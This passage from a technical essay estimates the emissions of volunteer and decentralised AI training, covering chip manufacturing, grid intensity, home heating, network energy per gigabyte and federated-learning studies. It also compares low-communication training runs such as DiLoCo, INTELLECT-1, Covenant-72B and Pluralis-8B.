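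The most that sahajBERT could have saved is the V100s' share of manufacturing emissions. Eight GPUs running for 14.4 days make 2,765 GPU-hours. The other inputs below are the power and PUE that OpenAI gave for GPT-3's V100s, the US grid average for 2020 and the Allen Institute's manufacturing figure for the H100:

> manufacturing: 2,765 GPU-hours × 0.013 kg = 36 kg
>
> electricity: 2,765 GPU-hours × 0.330 kW × 1.10 × 0.429 kg/kWh = 431 kg

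Avoiding all the manufacturing emissions would therefore have saved 8% of the V100 run's footprint. On a grid that emits 30 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, generating the electricity would have emitted about 30 kg, and the saving would have been more than half of the footprint.

Whether the volunteers used more electricity than the V100s depends on which devices they used, and nobody has published the mix. If 25 devices were active on average, they ran for 4,800 hours in total. They used less electricity than the V100s if they drew less than 190 watts each on average, or less than 116 watts if the organisers' 16 T4s were in addition to the 25. Nvidia rates the T4 at 70 watts, without the rest of the computer. Kaggle offered P100s, which draw about 296 watts with their share of the server. A run mostly on T4s would probably have used less electricity than the V100s, and one mostly on P100s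 would have used more.

The model might also not have existed without the volunteers. Diskin and colleagues wanted to help groups that can't afford large clusters. They estimate that renting eight V100s costs $16,898 a month, while a volunteer run with similar performance costs its organisers $257. If the alternative to sahajBERT was no model, the run avoided no data-centre emissions, and all its electricity was additional. The run may well still have been worthwhile, because the language has 230 million native speakers and few models.

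### When an old chip beats a new one

Suppose that using an old chip really does prevent the purchase of a new one. The old chip's manufacturing emissions are a sunk cost, so it is better on any grid below this carbon intensity:

> threshold = new chip's embodied emissions per operation ÷ (old chip's electricity per operation − new chip's electricity per operation)

Schneider and colleagues publish all the inputs for Google's TPUs. For a TPU v5e and its successor, the v6e, the threshold is:

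> 38 g ÷ (2.16 kWh − 0.86 kWh) = 29 g/kWh

The table repeats the calculation for other pairs. All quantities are per 10^18 operations, and the electricity includes the data centre's overhead.

| Existing chip | New chip | Electricity, existing (kWh) | Electricity, new (kWh) | Embodied, new (g) | Existing chip is better below (g/kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v4i | v6e | 2.53 | 0.86 | 38 | 23 |
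| v5e | v6e | 2.16 | 0.86 | 38 | 29 |
| v4 | v5p | 1.93 | 1.65 | 58 | 207 |
| v4i | v5e | 2.53 | 2.16 | 103 | 278 |

Replacing a v5e with a v6e after a year would reduce emissions on almost any grid. France's grid, at about 30 grams including upstream emissions, is at the threshold. A v4 is worth keeping on many more grids because the v5p improved on it so little. On the Texas grid that powered Olmo 3, at 332 grams, all four replacements reduce emissions. Google's later figures for Ironwood imply a threshold of only about 12 grams for replacing a v5p, if the company's grid average was still close to its 2023 level.

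The high thresholds are also the least certain, because they depend on a small difference between two measurements. If the v4 used 5% less electricity than Google reports, its threshold would rise from 207 to about 320 grams. If it used 5% more, the threshold would fall to about 150.

Other studies of hardware lifetimes find that keeping a machine longer reduces emissions only up to a point. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) puts the best lifespan for AI chips that run finished models at three to six years or more. *ReGate* (2025) finds a similar trade-off using the embodied emissions of the TPU v4 and v5p. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) puts the best lifespan at around ten years for scientific computing servers on a low-carbon grid.

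These thresholds apply only where using the old chip avoids buying a new one. If a v6e is already installed and idle, using it has a lower carbon footprint than using the v5e on every grid.

### Gaming cards and second-hand GPUs

The paper's experiments allow a rough comparison between gaming cards and data-centre GPUs. Diskin and colleagues trained an image model on eight V100s, on sixteen GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards, and on both together. Nvidia rates the V100 at 300 watts and the 1080 Ti at 250, so the V100s would draw 2,400 watts in total and the gaming cards 4,000.

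The combined group beat the V100s by 40% and the gaming cards by 52%. The gaming cards took 1.25 times as long as the V100s if these percentages describe time saved, or 1.09 times as long if they describe higher speed. The gaming cards therefore used 1.8 to 2.1 times as much electricity for the same training, not counting the computers around them. One reason is that a 1080 Ti, unlike a V100, can't work faster by using lower-precision numbers.

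The gaming cards use about 0.54 to 0.63 kilowatt-hours to do the work a V100 does in one hour, compared with 0.33 for the V100 at a PUE of 1.10. If a new V100 would have to be made, adding 13 grams of manufacturing emissions per hour, the gaming cards cause lower emissions on grids below roughly 44 to 61 grams per kilowatt-hour. On a 400-gram grid, the same work would cause 217 to 250 grams of emissions on the gaming cards and 145 grams on a new V100. The 13-gram figure is for a later and larger GPU, so the true threshold is probably lower.

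Newer gaming cards do better. *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) gives a performance per watt of 0.37 to 0.55 for a small computer with an RTX 4090, and 0.55 to 0.63 for a server with eight A100s. The small computer can match or beat the server when a job uses only one of the server's GPUs, because the rest of the server still draws power, but a large training run would use all eight. The comparison is also between a recent gaming card and an older data-centre GPU.

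A home computer can use less energy than a computing centre's large GPU when the model is too small to keep that GPU busy. *How to use model architecture and training environment to estimate the energy* (del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) compared three machines training an image model of about 3 million parameters. An old GTX 750 Ti used 32% less energy per image than an RTX 3090 in a computing centre, and an RTX 3070 used 44% less. The RTX 3090 was busy only 23% of the time but still drew 149 watts on average.

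These energy figures appear to cover only the GPUs. The GTX 750 Ti drew 28 watts, but it took more than three and a half times as long as the RTX 3090. If the rest of each computer drew 50 watts, the computer with the GTX 750 Ti would have used about 40% more energy than the one in the computing centre. The one with the RTX 3070 would still have used less than the computing centre's machine, because it was also faster.

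Research on reusing data-centre GPUs mostly concerns inference, which means running finished models. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s for a year. Only one GPU failed permanently, so age need not prevent reuse. But on a grid with China's energy mix, the V100s emitted 6.65 grams of CO2 per million tokens when running a model with 8 billion parameters, even with their manufacturing emissions set to zero. A new B200 emitted 1.84 grams, including its manufacturing. With a model of 70 billion parameters, the V100s emitted about 40 times as much as the B200, because each V100 has only 16 GB of memory and the model must be spread over many of them.

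On wind power, the gap for the smaller model narrowed to 0.11 grams for the V100s against 0.07 for the B200. Better manufacturing data might close it. Cao and colleagues estimate about 75 kg of CO2e for the B200's chips, but Nvidia's figure plus a share of the server comes to about 600 kg. Spread over five years, those manufacturing emissions alone come to 0.06 grams per million tokens.

Old GPUs can also work alongside new ones. *GreenLLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cut emissions from inference by up to 40.6% by moving part of the work from an A100 to a T4 or V100. In one of its methods, a small model on the old GPU drafts text and a large model on the new GPU checks it. For models of up to a billion parameters, the old GPUs tended to use less energy per token than the A100.

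These inference results don't apply directly to training, which needs more memory per parameter and spends most of its time on arithmetic. The speed of text generation depends more on how fast a GPU can read its memory.

### Cooling in a data centre and at home

How much cooling energy volunteers could save depends on the data centre they replace. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 and says that its overhead is 83% below the industry average, which implies an industry PUE of about 1.53. Avoiding all the overhead, which includes power lost in distribution as well as cooling, would save 8% of the electricity at Google and 35% at an average data centre.

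*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) makes the same argument about phones and tablets, and puts cooling at 30–40% of a data centre's energy. That is close to the total overhead of an average data centre, but four times too high for one like Google's. The sahajBERT volunteers who used Colab and Kaggle saved no cooling energy, because their GPUs were in data centres.

A home computer's power supply turns some of the electricity into heat before it reaches the processor. A server's power supply does too, but it is often more efficient. If the home computer loses 8% more than the server, that cancels its cooling advantage over Google's data centres. *Green Algorithms* (2020), the paper on the online calculator of that name, concludes that large data centres are generally more efficient than personal servers because they optimise cooling and power supply.

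Anderson notes that homes generally don't use air conditioning to cool computers, and that in a cool climate their heat helps to warm the building, so the net energy use "may be zero". He considers it unclear whether volunteers' computers or data centres are more efficient overall.

The answer depends on how the home is heated or cooled. The table shows the additional emissions when a computer uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity from a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. It assumes that an air conditioner or heat pump moves three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and that a gas boiler emits 220 grams per kilowatt-hour of heat.

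| Where the computer runs | Net electricity (kWh) | Net emissions (g CO2e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre with a PUE of 1.09 | 1.09 | 436 |
| Home that needs no heating or cooling | 1.00 | 400 |
| Home with air conditioning | 1.33 | 533 |
| Home with a heat pump, in winter | 0.67 | 267 |
| Home with a gas boiler, in winter | 1.00 | 180 |
| Home with electric radiators, in winter | 0 | 0 |

Using the computer's heat to warm a home can therefore save much more emissions than doing without a data centre's cooling system. If the home has electric radiators, even an inefficient gaming card adds no emissions, as long as a thermostat reduces the radiators' output by the same amount.

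A computer's heat is useful only when the room needs heating. Most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and eastern India, where that heat would seldom replace heating and would often increase the need for air conditioning. A volunteer project could in principle favour homes that need heat, but a run of several months would have to move between hemispheres as the seasons changed.

In homes that need no heating, hardware efficiency matters more than cooling. Volunteers save 8% by avoiding Google's overhead, but the 1080 Tis used 80 to 110% more electricity.

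### How to count a shared home computer

A training run's footprint should include only the electricity it adds to a home computer's normal consumption. For example, a desktop might draw 60 watts when idle and 360 watts when training. Training then adds 300 watts if the owner would have left the computer on anyway, or the full 360 if the owner leaves it on overnight only to train.

Whether the owner would have left the computer on anyway changes the result by only a sixth for this desktop, but it matters more for small machines. The GTX 750 Ti in del Rey and colleagues' experiment drew 28 watts. If the rest of the computer used 50 watts, training would add 28 watts if the computer would have been on anyway and 78 watts if not. The card's 32% advantage over the computing centre holds only in the first case.

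If only the extra power used for training is counted for a volunteer's desktop, the same rule has to apply to the data centre. According to Schneider and colleagues, idle machines still draw about 60% of their average power. If the alternative to the desktop is an idle server that will stay on regardless, that server's idle power shouldn't be counted either. Otherwise, volunteer training would look better than it is.

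*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) estimates that moving training from data-centre GPUs to devices people already own would cut total emissions by a factor of 6 for smartphones and 3.5 for laptops, even after including emissions from communication. The estimate counts only the extra energy the devices use, because their owners bought them for other purposes. This is reasonable if the work would otherwise require a new data-centre GPU, but the saving would be smaller if the GPU is already installed.

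Emissions also depend on the grid. Volunteers use whatever electricity is available where they live, while a developer can choose a data centre on a clean grid. *Green Algorithms* recommends using average carbon intensity for a permanent move, because utilities will plan for the new demand. A volunteer run that lasts a week or two is closer to a temporary change, which calls for marginal intensity.

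The result can also change if owners buy hardware in order to take part. Diskin and colleagues describe marketplaces that pay people for the use of their GPUs. The payments might keep an old card in service, but they might also persuade someone to buy a new one, whose manufacturing emissions would then count towards the training. Volunteers are unpaid and bear an estimated $9 to $30 a month in electricity and internet costs, so they have less reason to buy hardware for training.

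Heavy use could also wear out a card sooner. If making the card emitted 150 kg and training shortened its life from five years to four, the training would account for an additional 30 kg. Eight hours of training a day at an extra 300 watts would use about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over those four years. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would emit 1,400 kg, and the wear would add only about 2%. The wear would add more than a quarter on a grid that emits 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, where the electricity would emit 105 kg.

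## Federated learning on phones: how much the network adds

Diskin and colleagues warned that network traffic might cancel part of what volunteers save on manufacturing and cooling, but they did not estimate how much. The best evidence comes from federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without uploading their data. Like many volunteers' computers, these devices sit in homes and exchange updates over ordinary internet connections. Several research groups have estimated the emissions.

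In each round of federated training, a server sends the current model to some of the available devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new model. Each participating device therefore downloads and uploads the whole model once per round. Companies use this method mainly for privacy. A keyboard app, for example, can learn to predict words without anyone collecting what people type. According to Diskin and colleagues, federated methods are designed for privacy more than efficiency and often leave most of the devices' computing power unused. Federated learning is therefore a better guide to volunteers' network footprint than to their computing footprint.

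### Adding the network reverses the result

The earliest study, *Can Federated Learning Save The Planet?* (Qiu, Parcollet and colleagues, 2020), favoured federated learning. It compared an Nvidia V100 GPU with ten Tegra X2 boards, small Nvidia computers that drew about 5 watts each. Each setup trained a model to classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The GPU reached 60% accuracy in 48 seconds, and the boards took about ten minutes. Despite the longer run, the boards emitted 2.3 grams of CO2 on the US grid, compared with 2.1 grams for the GPU in a data centre with a PUE of 1.11 and 3.1 grams at a PUE of 1.67, the world average in 2019.

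These figures assume that each board holds an even mix of the ten categories. Real users' data differ from person to person, and training takes longer when the server averages models that have learned different things. When Qiu and colleagues gave half the boards more pictures from some categories and the other half more from the rest, emissions rose to between 8.9 and 10.9 grams. They acknowledge that their figures leave out all network energy.

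The same team then added the network. Qiu, Parcollet and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look into the Carbon Footprint of Federated Learning*, counted the power of a router and of the waiting device for as long as each transfer lasts:

> network energy per device and round = model size × (1 ÷ download speed + 1 ÷ upload speed) × (router power + device's idle power)

This time they found that federated learning could emit a hundred times as much as a data centre, or more. The table gives their results in grams of CO2e for the UK grid, with Tegra X2 boards, uneven data and whichever settings emitted least. The network's shares are calculated from their published energy and emissions figures.

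| Task | Data centre, PUE 1.11 | Data centre, PUE 1.67 | Federated | Network's share of federated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.8 | 1.3 | 94.7 | 91% |
| Ten spoken commands | 3.4 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 67% |
| Italian speech recognition | 96 | 145 | 140 | 29% |
| ImageNet pictures | 303 | 457 | 866 | 6% |

The network's share is smaller when devices compute for longer between transfers. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, used the same type of model, with about 11 million parameters, so each transfer took about the same energy. But in each round, a board computed for about eight minutes on ImageNet and only four seconds on CIFAR-10.

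The network accounts for only part of the reversal. Without it, the CIFAR-10 boards would still have emitted about 8.5 grams, more than six times as much as the data centre with the higher PUE. Uneven data caused much of this excess by raising the number of rounds from 180, with an even mix, to 580. Volunteers who all stream the same training text, as in the sahajBERT run, avoid these extra rounds.

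The Italian speech task is a good test of whether avoiding a data centre's cooling makes up for the network's emissions, because the boards and the GPU used similar amounts of electricity for training (354 and 308 watt-hours). Federated learning emitted slightly less than a data centre with a PUE of 1.67 but 46% more than one with a PUE of 1.11, so avoiding the overhead offset the network's emissions only for the less efficient data centre.

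Devices can also reduce transfers by doing more work per round. With one averaging method, Qiu and colleagues had each CIFAR-10 board go through its data five times per round instead of once, which cut emissions from 273 to 131 grams. On ImageNet, where computation uses most of the electricity, the same change raised emissions from 1,507 to 2,435 grams.

### Measurements on real phones

Meta runs federated learning on users' phones. *Green Federated Learning* (Yousefpour, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports hundreds of experiments that used this system to train a small language model to predict the next word. The phones trained on public Reddit comments, downloaded beforehand, instead of users' own messages. They took part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, usually Wi-Fi.

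The system recorded how long each phone spent downloading, calculating and uploading. Yousefpour and colleagues multiplied these times by manufacturers' power figures for 210 common Android models. For the network, they added up the energy per bit of every device on the route, from the Wi-Fi access point through several routers to the data centre's switch.

| Part of the system | Share of emissions |
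| --- | --- |
| Calculation on the phones | 46–50% |
| Uploads | 27–29% |
| Downloads | 22–24% |
| Servers | 1–2% |

A task lasting a few days emitted 5 to 20 kg of CO2e. Yousefpour and colleagues expect a deployed model to emit about ten times as much as their experiments, which stopped early. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2022), who estimated that one federated model emitted up to 80 kg, more than a larger transformer trained on AI accelerators. If that transformer was the original 2017 model, the comparison depends on the accelerators used, because the run on eight P100s emitted 136 kg.

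Emissions rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds times the number of phones training at once. Using ten times as many phones shortened training by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, so emissions rose five- to sevenfold. Settings that produced models of similar accuracy differed in emissions by a factor of up to 200. In a run like sahajBERT's, where the batch size is fixed, extra volunteers would not waste computing in this way, but they would still add network traffic.

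Google compared training on phones with training in its data centres, using a model with only about 10,000 parameters that estimates what kind of place a phone is in. Processing ten million examples took 47 kilojoules on a TPU and its server, and an estimated 567 kilojoules with federated learning, twelve times as much. The average phone held 16 examples and went through them ten times, so the job needed 62,500 separate sessions. The servers that coordinate those sessions used about two thirds of the 567 kilojoules. The comparison is rough, because the TPU was almost idle and the figure for the servers is an average over all of Google's federated models.

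Google also counted the phones' chargers, which waste about twice as much electricity as the phones use. Together, the phones and chargers draw 3.1 times as much electricity as the phones use. The equivalent ratio for a cloud data centre, its PUE, is 1.10. But most of the waste comes from chargers left plugged in with no phone attached or with a phone that is already full. Google's figures imply that only about 3.6 of the 20 watt-hours wasted per phone each day are lost during charging. One additional kilowatt-hour of training would therefore take about 1.4 kilowatt-hours from the socket, not 3.1.

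Even with this smaller overhead, the phones would emit about a hundred times as much as Google's data centre in Oklahoma. The twelvefold difference in energy use explains part of the gap, and the carbon intensity of the electricity explains most of the rest. Google puts the world average at 475 grams per kilowatt-hour and its Oklahoma electricity, with hourly matching, at 74. A developer could choose phones in countries with clean grids, but Yousefpour and colleagues point out that this would under-represent users in the Global South. The model might then work less well for them.

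*Modular Federated Learning* (2025), a review of the field, still relies on the older studies by Wu and colleagues and by Yousefpour and colleagues for its discussion of emissions. The network figures in those studies are the most likely to be out of date, because the energy used per gigabyte has fallen quickly.

### Energy per gigabyte

The usual way to estimate the energy used by a data transfer is to divide the network's total electricity use by all the data it carries, then multiply by the size of the transfer. Published values for electricity use per gigabyte once differed by up to five orders of magnitude, from 136 kilowatt-hours for 2000 to 0.004 for 2008. Aslan, Mayers and colleagues (2017), in *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission*, examined 14 studies and found that much of the disagreement came from what each study counted. Some included data centres and users' own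 computers, while others covered only the core of the internet.

Aslan and colleagues recalculated the estimates for the same part of the system, the core network and the fixed lines that connect homes to it. They estimated 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte for 2015 and found that the value had halved about every two years since 2000. Their figures exclude home routers and apply only to developed countries.

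People often apply the 2015 figure of 0.06 kWh/GB to later years without adjusting it. Mytton warns against this in *Approaches to calculating network / website energy and carbon* and gives 0.0065 kWh/GB for 2020, although halving the 2015 figure every two years would give about 0.011. The methodology of Scope3, a company that estimates the emissions of advertising, assigns the 0.06 to 2020 instead of 2015. Continuing the halving from 2020 would give results almost six times too high.

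The decline in energy per gigabyte may also have slowed. Scope3 now uses 0.0165 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte for fixed networks, based on 2023 data from French operators. The earlier trend, a halving every two years, would give 0.0038 for that year. Part of the difference may come from what the French figure covers, but slower traffic growth would have a similar effect. Fixed broadband traffic grew by about 25% a year between 2019 and 2024, which would have halved the energy per gigabyte every three years if the networks' electricity use had stayed constant.

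The estimate for Meta's phones depends heavily on the age of the network figures, which Yousefpour and colleagues took from a paper published in 2015. If the energy per bit had halved every two years until 2023, uploads and downloads would have made up only about 6% of emissions instead of half. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the phones' Wi-Fi radios also use power during transfers.

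For CIFAR-10, an average per gigabyte would have produced a much larger estimate than the one Qiu and colleagues published. Their boards sent and received a model of about 45 megabytes in each of 580 rounds, with ten boards per round:

> 580 rounds × 10 boards × 2 transfers × 0.045 GB ≈ 520 GB

The training pictures take up only about 0.15 GB. *Modular Federated Learning* notes that federated learning saves the bandwidth of uploading people's data, but here the model updates used several thousand times as much. At 0.0075 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, the trend's value for 2021, this traffic would use 3.9 kilowatt-hours and emit about 1.1 kg on the UK grid. The published total is 94.7 grams because Qiu and colleagues counted only a router's power for the seconds each transfer took. Their method also gives lower energy estimates for faster connections, so the same traffic took about a third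 as much energy in France as in the UK.

### Networks that draw nearly constant power

Sending twice as much data doesn't double a network's electricity use. Routers and switches stay on all day to handle the busiest hour, and they draw nearly as much power when traffic is light. Mytton, Lundén and Malmodin (2024), in *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume*, therefore argue that average figures per gigabyte, which imply that electricity use is proportional to data, are not enough to estimate a network's real consumption. Their alternative, the power model, combines a baseline that hardly changes with a small addition that depends on traffic.

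Transferring data can add very little to the power a network connection uses. Mytton cites an example where an hour of Netflix raises the power of a fixed broadband connection by 0.2 watts. In one household with a fibre connection, the power of the modem and router usually varied by about 1%. Downloading at more than 400 megabits per second added 0.3 watts over a cable and 2.5 to 5.5 watts over Wi-Fi.

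In operators' annual figures, energy use does not rise in proportion to traffic. According to Mytton, traffic at the Spanish company Telefónica more than tripled after 2016 while energy use fell by 2.4%. Ericsson's *Operational electricity consumption of European telecom network operators nearly constant* (2025) reports that European operators' electricity use stayed level from 2015 to 2018 while their traffic tripled. Ericsson also finds that from 2007 to 2023, data traffic grew about 80-fold while the electricity use of the whole information and communications sector grew by a factor of 1.4.

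These totals are weaker evidence than they appear because operators replaced old equipment with more efficient models during those years. Their electricity use might have fallen if traffic had stayed the same. Mytton agrees that growing traffic eventually leads operators to add capacity, which uses more energy. *Energy consumption of data transfer* makes a similar objection to figures per gigabyte. In its model, higher video resolution increases total electricity use, even though the figure per gigabyte could fall and suggest an improvement.

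The energy use of mobile networks also depends more on traffic than that of fixed networks. In slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Manner accepts that ordinary network equipment uses about the same energy at any load but argues that "cellular is different". Radio capacity is limited, and operators plan and charge by the volume of data. This matters little for federated learning as Meta runs it, because the phones wait for an unmetered connection, but it would matter for volunteers who connected their computers through a mobile network.

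The method used to count network energy can change a study's result. Google's figure of 567 kilojoules for federated learning includes only the part of the broadband network's energy that varies with traffic, and is twelve times the data centre's 47 kilojoules. Adding a share of the energy that the network uses anyway raises the total to 2,300 kilojoules, nearly 50 times the data centre's figure. About three quarters of this larger total is electricity that the network would have used without the training.

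### sahajBERT's traffic under both methods

The average device in the sahajBERT run exchanged 6.95 GB an hour, or about 15 megabits per second. With the average per gigabyte from Aslan and colleagues, the network's share is:

> 0.06 kWh/GB in 2015, halved three times = 0.0075 kWh/GB in 2021
>
> 6.95 GB per hour × 0.0075 kWh/GB = 0.052 kWh per hour, or 52 W

That is about three quarters of the 70-watt limit of the organisers' T4s. Under the power model, sahajBERT's traffic would add only 0.6 watts, assuming that the Netflix stream in Mytton's example ran at 5 megabits per second and that power rises in proportion to speed.

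The table compares several published values. Scope3 cites the two for 2020 from a study for the EU.

| Method | Energy per GB (kWh) | Network power per device (W) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average, fixed network, 2015 | 0.06 | 417 |
| Average, fixed network, 2021 (trend) | 0.0075 | 52 |
| Average, fixed network, 2020 (EU study) | 0.03 | 209 |
| Average, mobile network, 2020 (EU study) | 0.14 | 973 |
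| Average, fixed network, 2023 (French data) | 0.0165 | 115 |
| Power model, fixed network | | about 0.6 |

These figures cover only the network, not the volunteers' computers. They also fit the actual run imperfectly because many of its devices were cloud GPUs, whose traffic passed between data centres rather than through the fixed lines to people's homes.

The 52-watt figure is high because the traffic was continuous. Ericsson puts European operators' electricity use at about 26 kilowatt-hours per subscription per year, which averages 3 watts. The average method therefore assigns one sahajBERT device the electricity of about 17 ordinary subscriptions. This is a reasonable way to divide the network's electricity use by traffic, but it does not mean that the network drew 52 watts more when a volunteer joined.

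If an average of 25 devices were active over eight days, they exchanged about 33,000 GB. At 0.0075 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, the network's share is 250 kilowatt-hours, or 107 kg of CO2e on the 2020 US grid. That is three times the manufacturing emissions sahajBERT could have avoided by not using V100s, which were at most 36 kg. At the EU study's 0.03 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, the network's share would be about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as the eight V100s would have used for the entire training. The power model gives about 3 kilowatt-hours and a little over 1 kg of CO2e.

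On a clean grid, the manufacturing saving can be larger than the network's share even with the average method. The two are equal at about 144 grams per kilowatt-hour:

> 36 kg ÷ 250 kWh = 0.144 kg/kWh

At 30 grams, the network's share would be 7.5 kg and the manufacturing saving would still be up to 36 kg. This calculation assumes the network runs on the same clean electricity as the volunteers' computers, which is unlikely if the volunteers live in several countries.

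An average per gigabyte gives the share of the network's electricity to assign to a training run, while the power model gives the additional electricity the network used because of the run. A fair comparison has to treat manufacturing the same way, so a report that credits volunteers with avoiding the V100s' share of manufacturing emissions should also assign them a share of the network's electricity. Someone choosing between existing V100s and volunteers' computers can ignore both shares.

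If volunteers do prevent the purchase of new GPUs, network emissions offset little of that saving in the short term. That might change if volunteer training became common. A few dozen devices will not make an operator install new equipment, but millions of homes exchanging 15 megabits per second during the busiest hours could. The additional routers would draw power all day, and manufacturing them would also cause emissions.

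## Language models trained over the internet: cutting communication

The devices that trained sahajBERT could exchange gradients over ordinary connections because the model had only 17 million parameters. Each exchange carries one number per parameter. At 16 bits per number, that is 34 MB for sahajBERT and 20 GB for a model with 10 billion parameters. On a 100-megabit connection, the larger exchange takes nearly half an hour:

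> 20 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 0.1 gigabits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

Ordinary training exchanges gradients after every step. A server with eight H100s needs about 23 seconds to compute one step of a 10-billion-parameter model, so if each exchange took 27 minutes, the server would be computing for 1.4% of the time. Inside a cluster, the same exchange takes about a second. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of decentralised training by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), puts links within a cluster at over 200 gigabits per second, while links between distant sites can drop to hundreds of megabits per second.

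A larger model has more data to send, but it also needs more arithmetic per step, which gives the network more time to send it. In models of ordinary design, the amounts of data and arithmetic grow roughly together. sahajBERT's other advantage, reusing the same parameters in every layer, doesn't carry over to such models.

### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for many steps. The best-known method comes from Google DeepMind, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to language models. One round works as follows:

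1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimiser, the outer one, uses the average to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

If one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites end the round with 0.90 and 0.94, the differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting this average from 1.00 gives 0.92, the result of plain federated averaging. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves further each time.

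Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 500, and sending fewer bits per parameter cuts it further. INTELLECT-1 (2024) used 8 bits per parameter. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes SparseLoCo, the method used for Covenant-72B (2026). In each block of 4,096 parameters, SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per parameter. Each site keeps the changes it didn't send and adds most of them to the next round's changes.

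The table applies these settings to a model with 10 billion parameters.

| Method | Bits per parameter | Steps between exchanges | Traffic per step (MB) | Seconds per step at 100 Mb/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 16 | 1 | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| DiLoCo at 16 bits | 16 | 500 | 40 | 3.2 |
| DiLoCo at 8 bits | 8 | 500 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Covenant-72B | 0.22 | 30 | 9 | 0.7 |

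These figures count one copy of the update. With the usual averaging method, each site sends and receives nearly two copies, and in Covenant-72B each site downloads a separate update from every other site. Later methods, such as the one in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), also let sites exchange updates while their GPUs keep working.

### INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B

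The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on three continents over 42 days. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. The servers computed for 38 minutes between data exchanges. An exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread across the United States, Europe and Asia. The GPUs therefore spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. On 100-megabit links, each exchange would have taken about 25 minutes, and the GPUs would have waited for two fifths of the time.

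The network's share of the electricity was small, even with a high average figure of 0.0165 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. INTELLECT-1 needed about 930 exchanges, and with 14 servers, the most that took part at once, each one sent and received about 37 GB per exchange:

> 930 exchanges × 14 servers × 37 GB × 0.0165 kWh/GB ≈ 8 MWh

If all 112 GPUs had run for the full 42 days at 0.97 kilowatts each, with a PUE of 1.2, they would have used about 130 megawatt-hours. The network adds 6% to that. Exchanging 16-bit gradients after every step would have multiplied the traffic by 200, and by this method the network would have used twelve times as much electricity as the GPUs.

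Covenant-72B was the largest model trained over the internet as of March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with suitable hardware could join and that participants earned rewards through a blockchain. Each participant alternated 20 minutes of computing with 70 seconds of communication, so it computed 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues give the connection speeds as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these don't fit the other numbers. At 0.22 bits per parameter, one participant's update is about 2 GB. Downloading 19 of them would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The 70 seconds would fit a link of roughly 4 gigabits per second, so the stated speeds may actually be in megabytes per second. If the links really were as slow as stated, the GPUs would have been computing for only about two thirds of the time.

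Both methods require every participant to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 160 GB for 10 billion parameters, far more than a gaming card has. Pluralis Research avoided this requirement by dividing its model, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive stages. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how each GPU holds one stage and passes its intermediate results on to the next. For a text of 4,096 tokens, these results would be 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, but the model's design compresses them a hundredfold. GPUs holding the same stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background.

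Traffic between stages grows with the model's width, while computation grows faster, with both width and depth. Larger models therefore need less bandwidth per calculation. A contributor to Pluralis-8B handled about 80 texts a minute, implying roughly 20 GB of traffic an hour. That is three times the traffic of a sahajBERT device, for a model 500 times as large.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Hardware | Share of time computing |
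| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1 | Up to 112 H100s | 83–96% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 | At least 8 B200s per participant, about 17 contributing at a time | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | 0.5 | About 60 contributed GPUs at a time and 44 of the company's own | 54% |

The last figure is GPU utilisation, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. It is low partly because Pluralis kept spare GPUs in the middle stages, so that departures wouldn't slow the run.

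### Quality against centrally trained models

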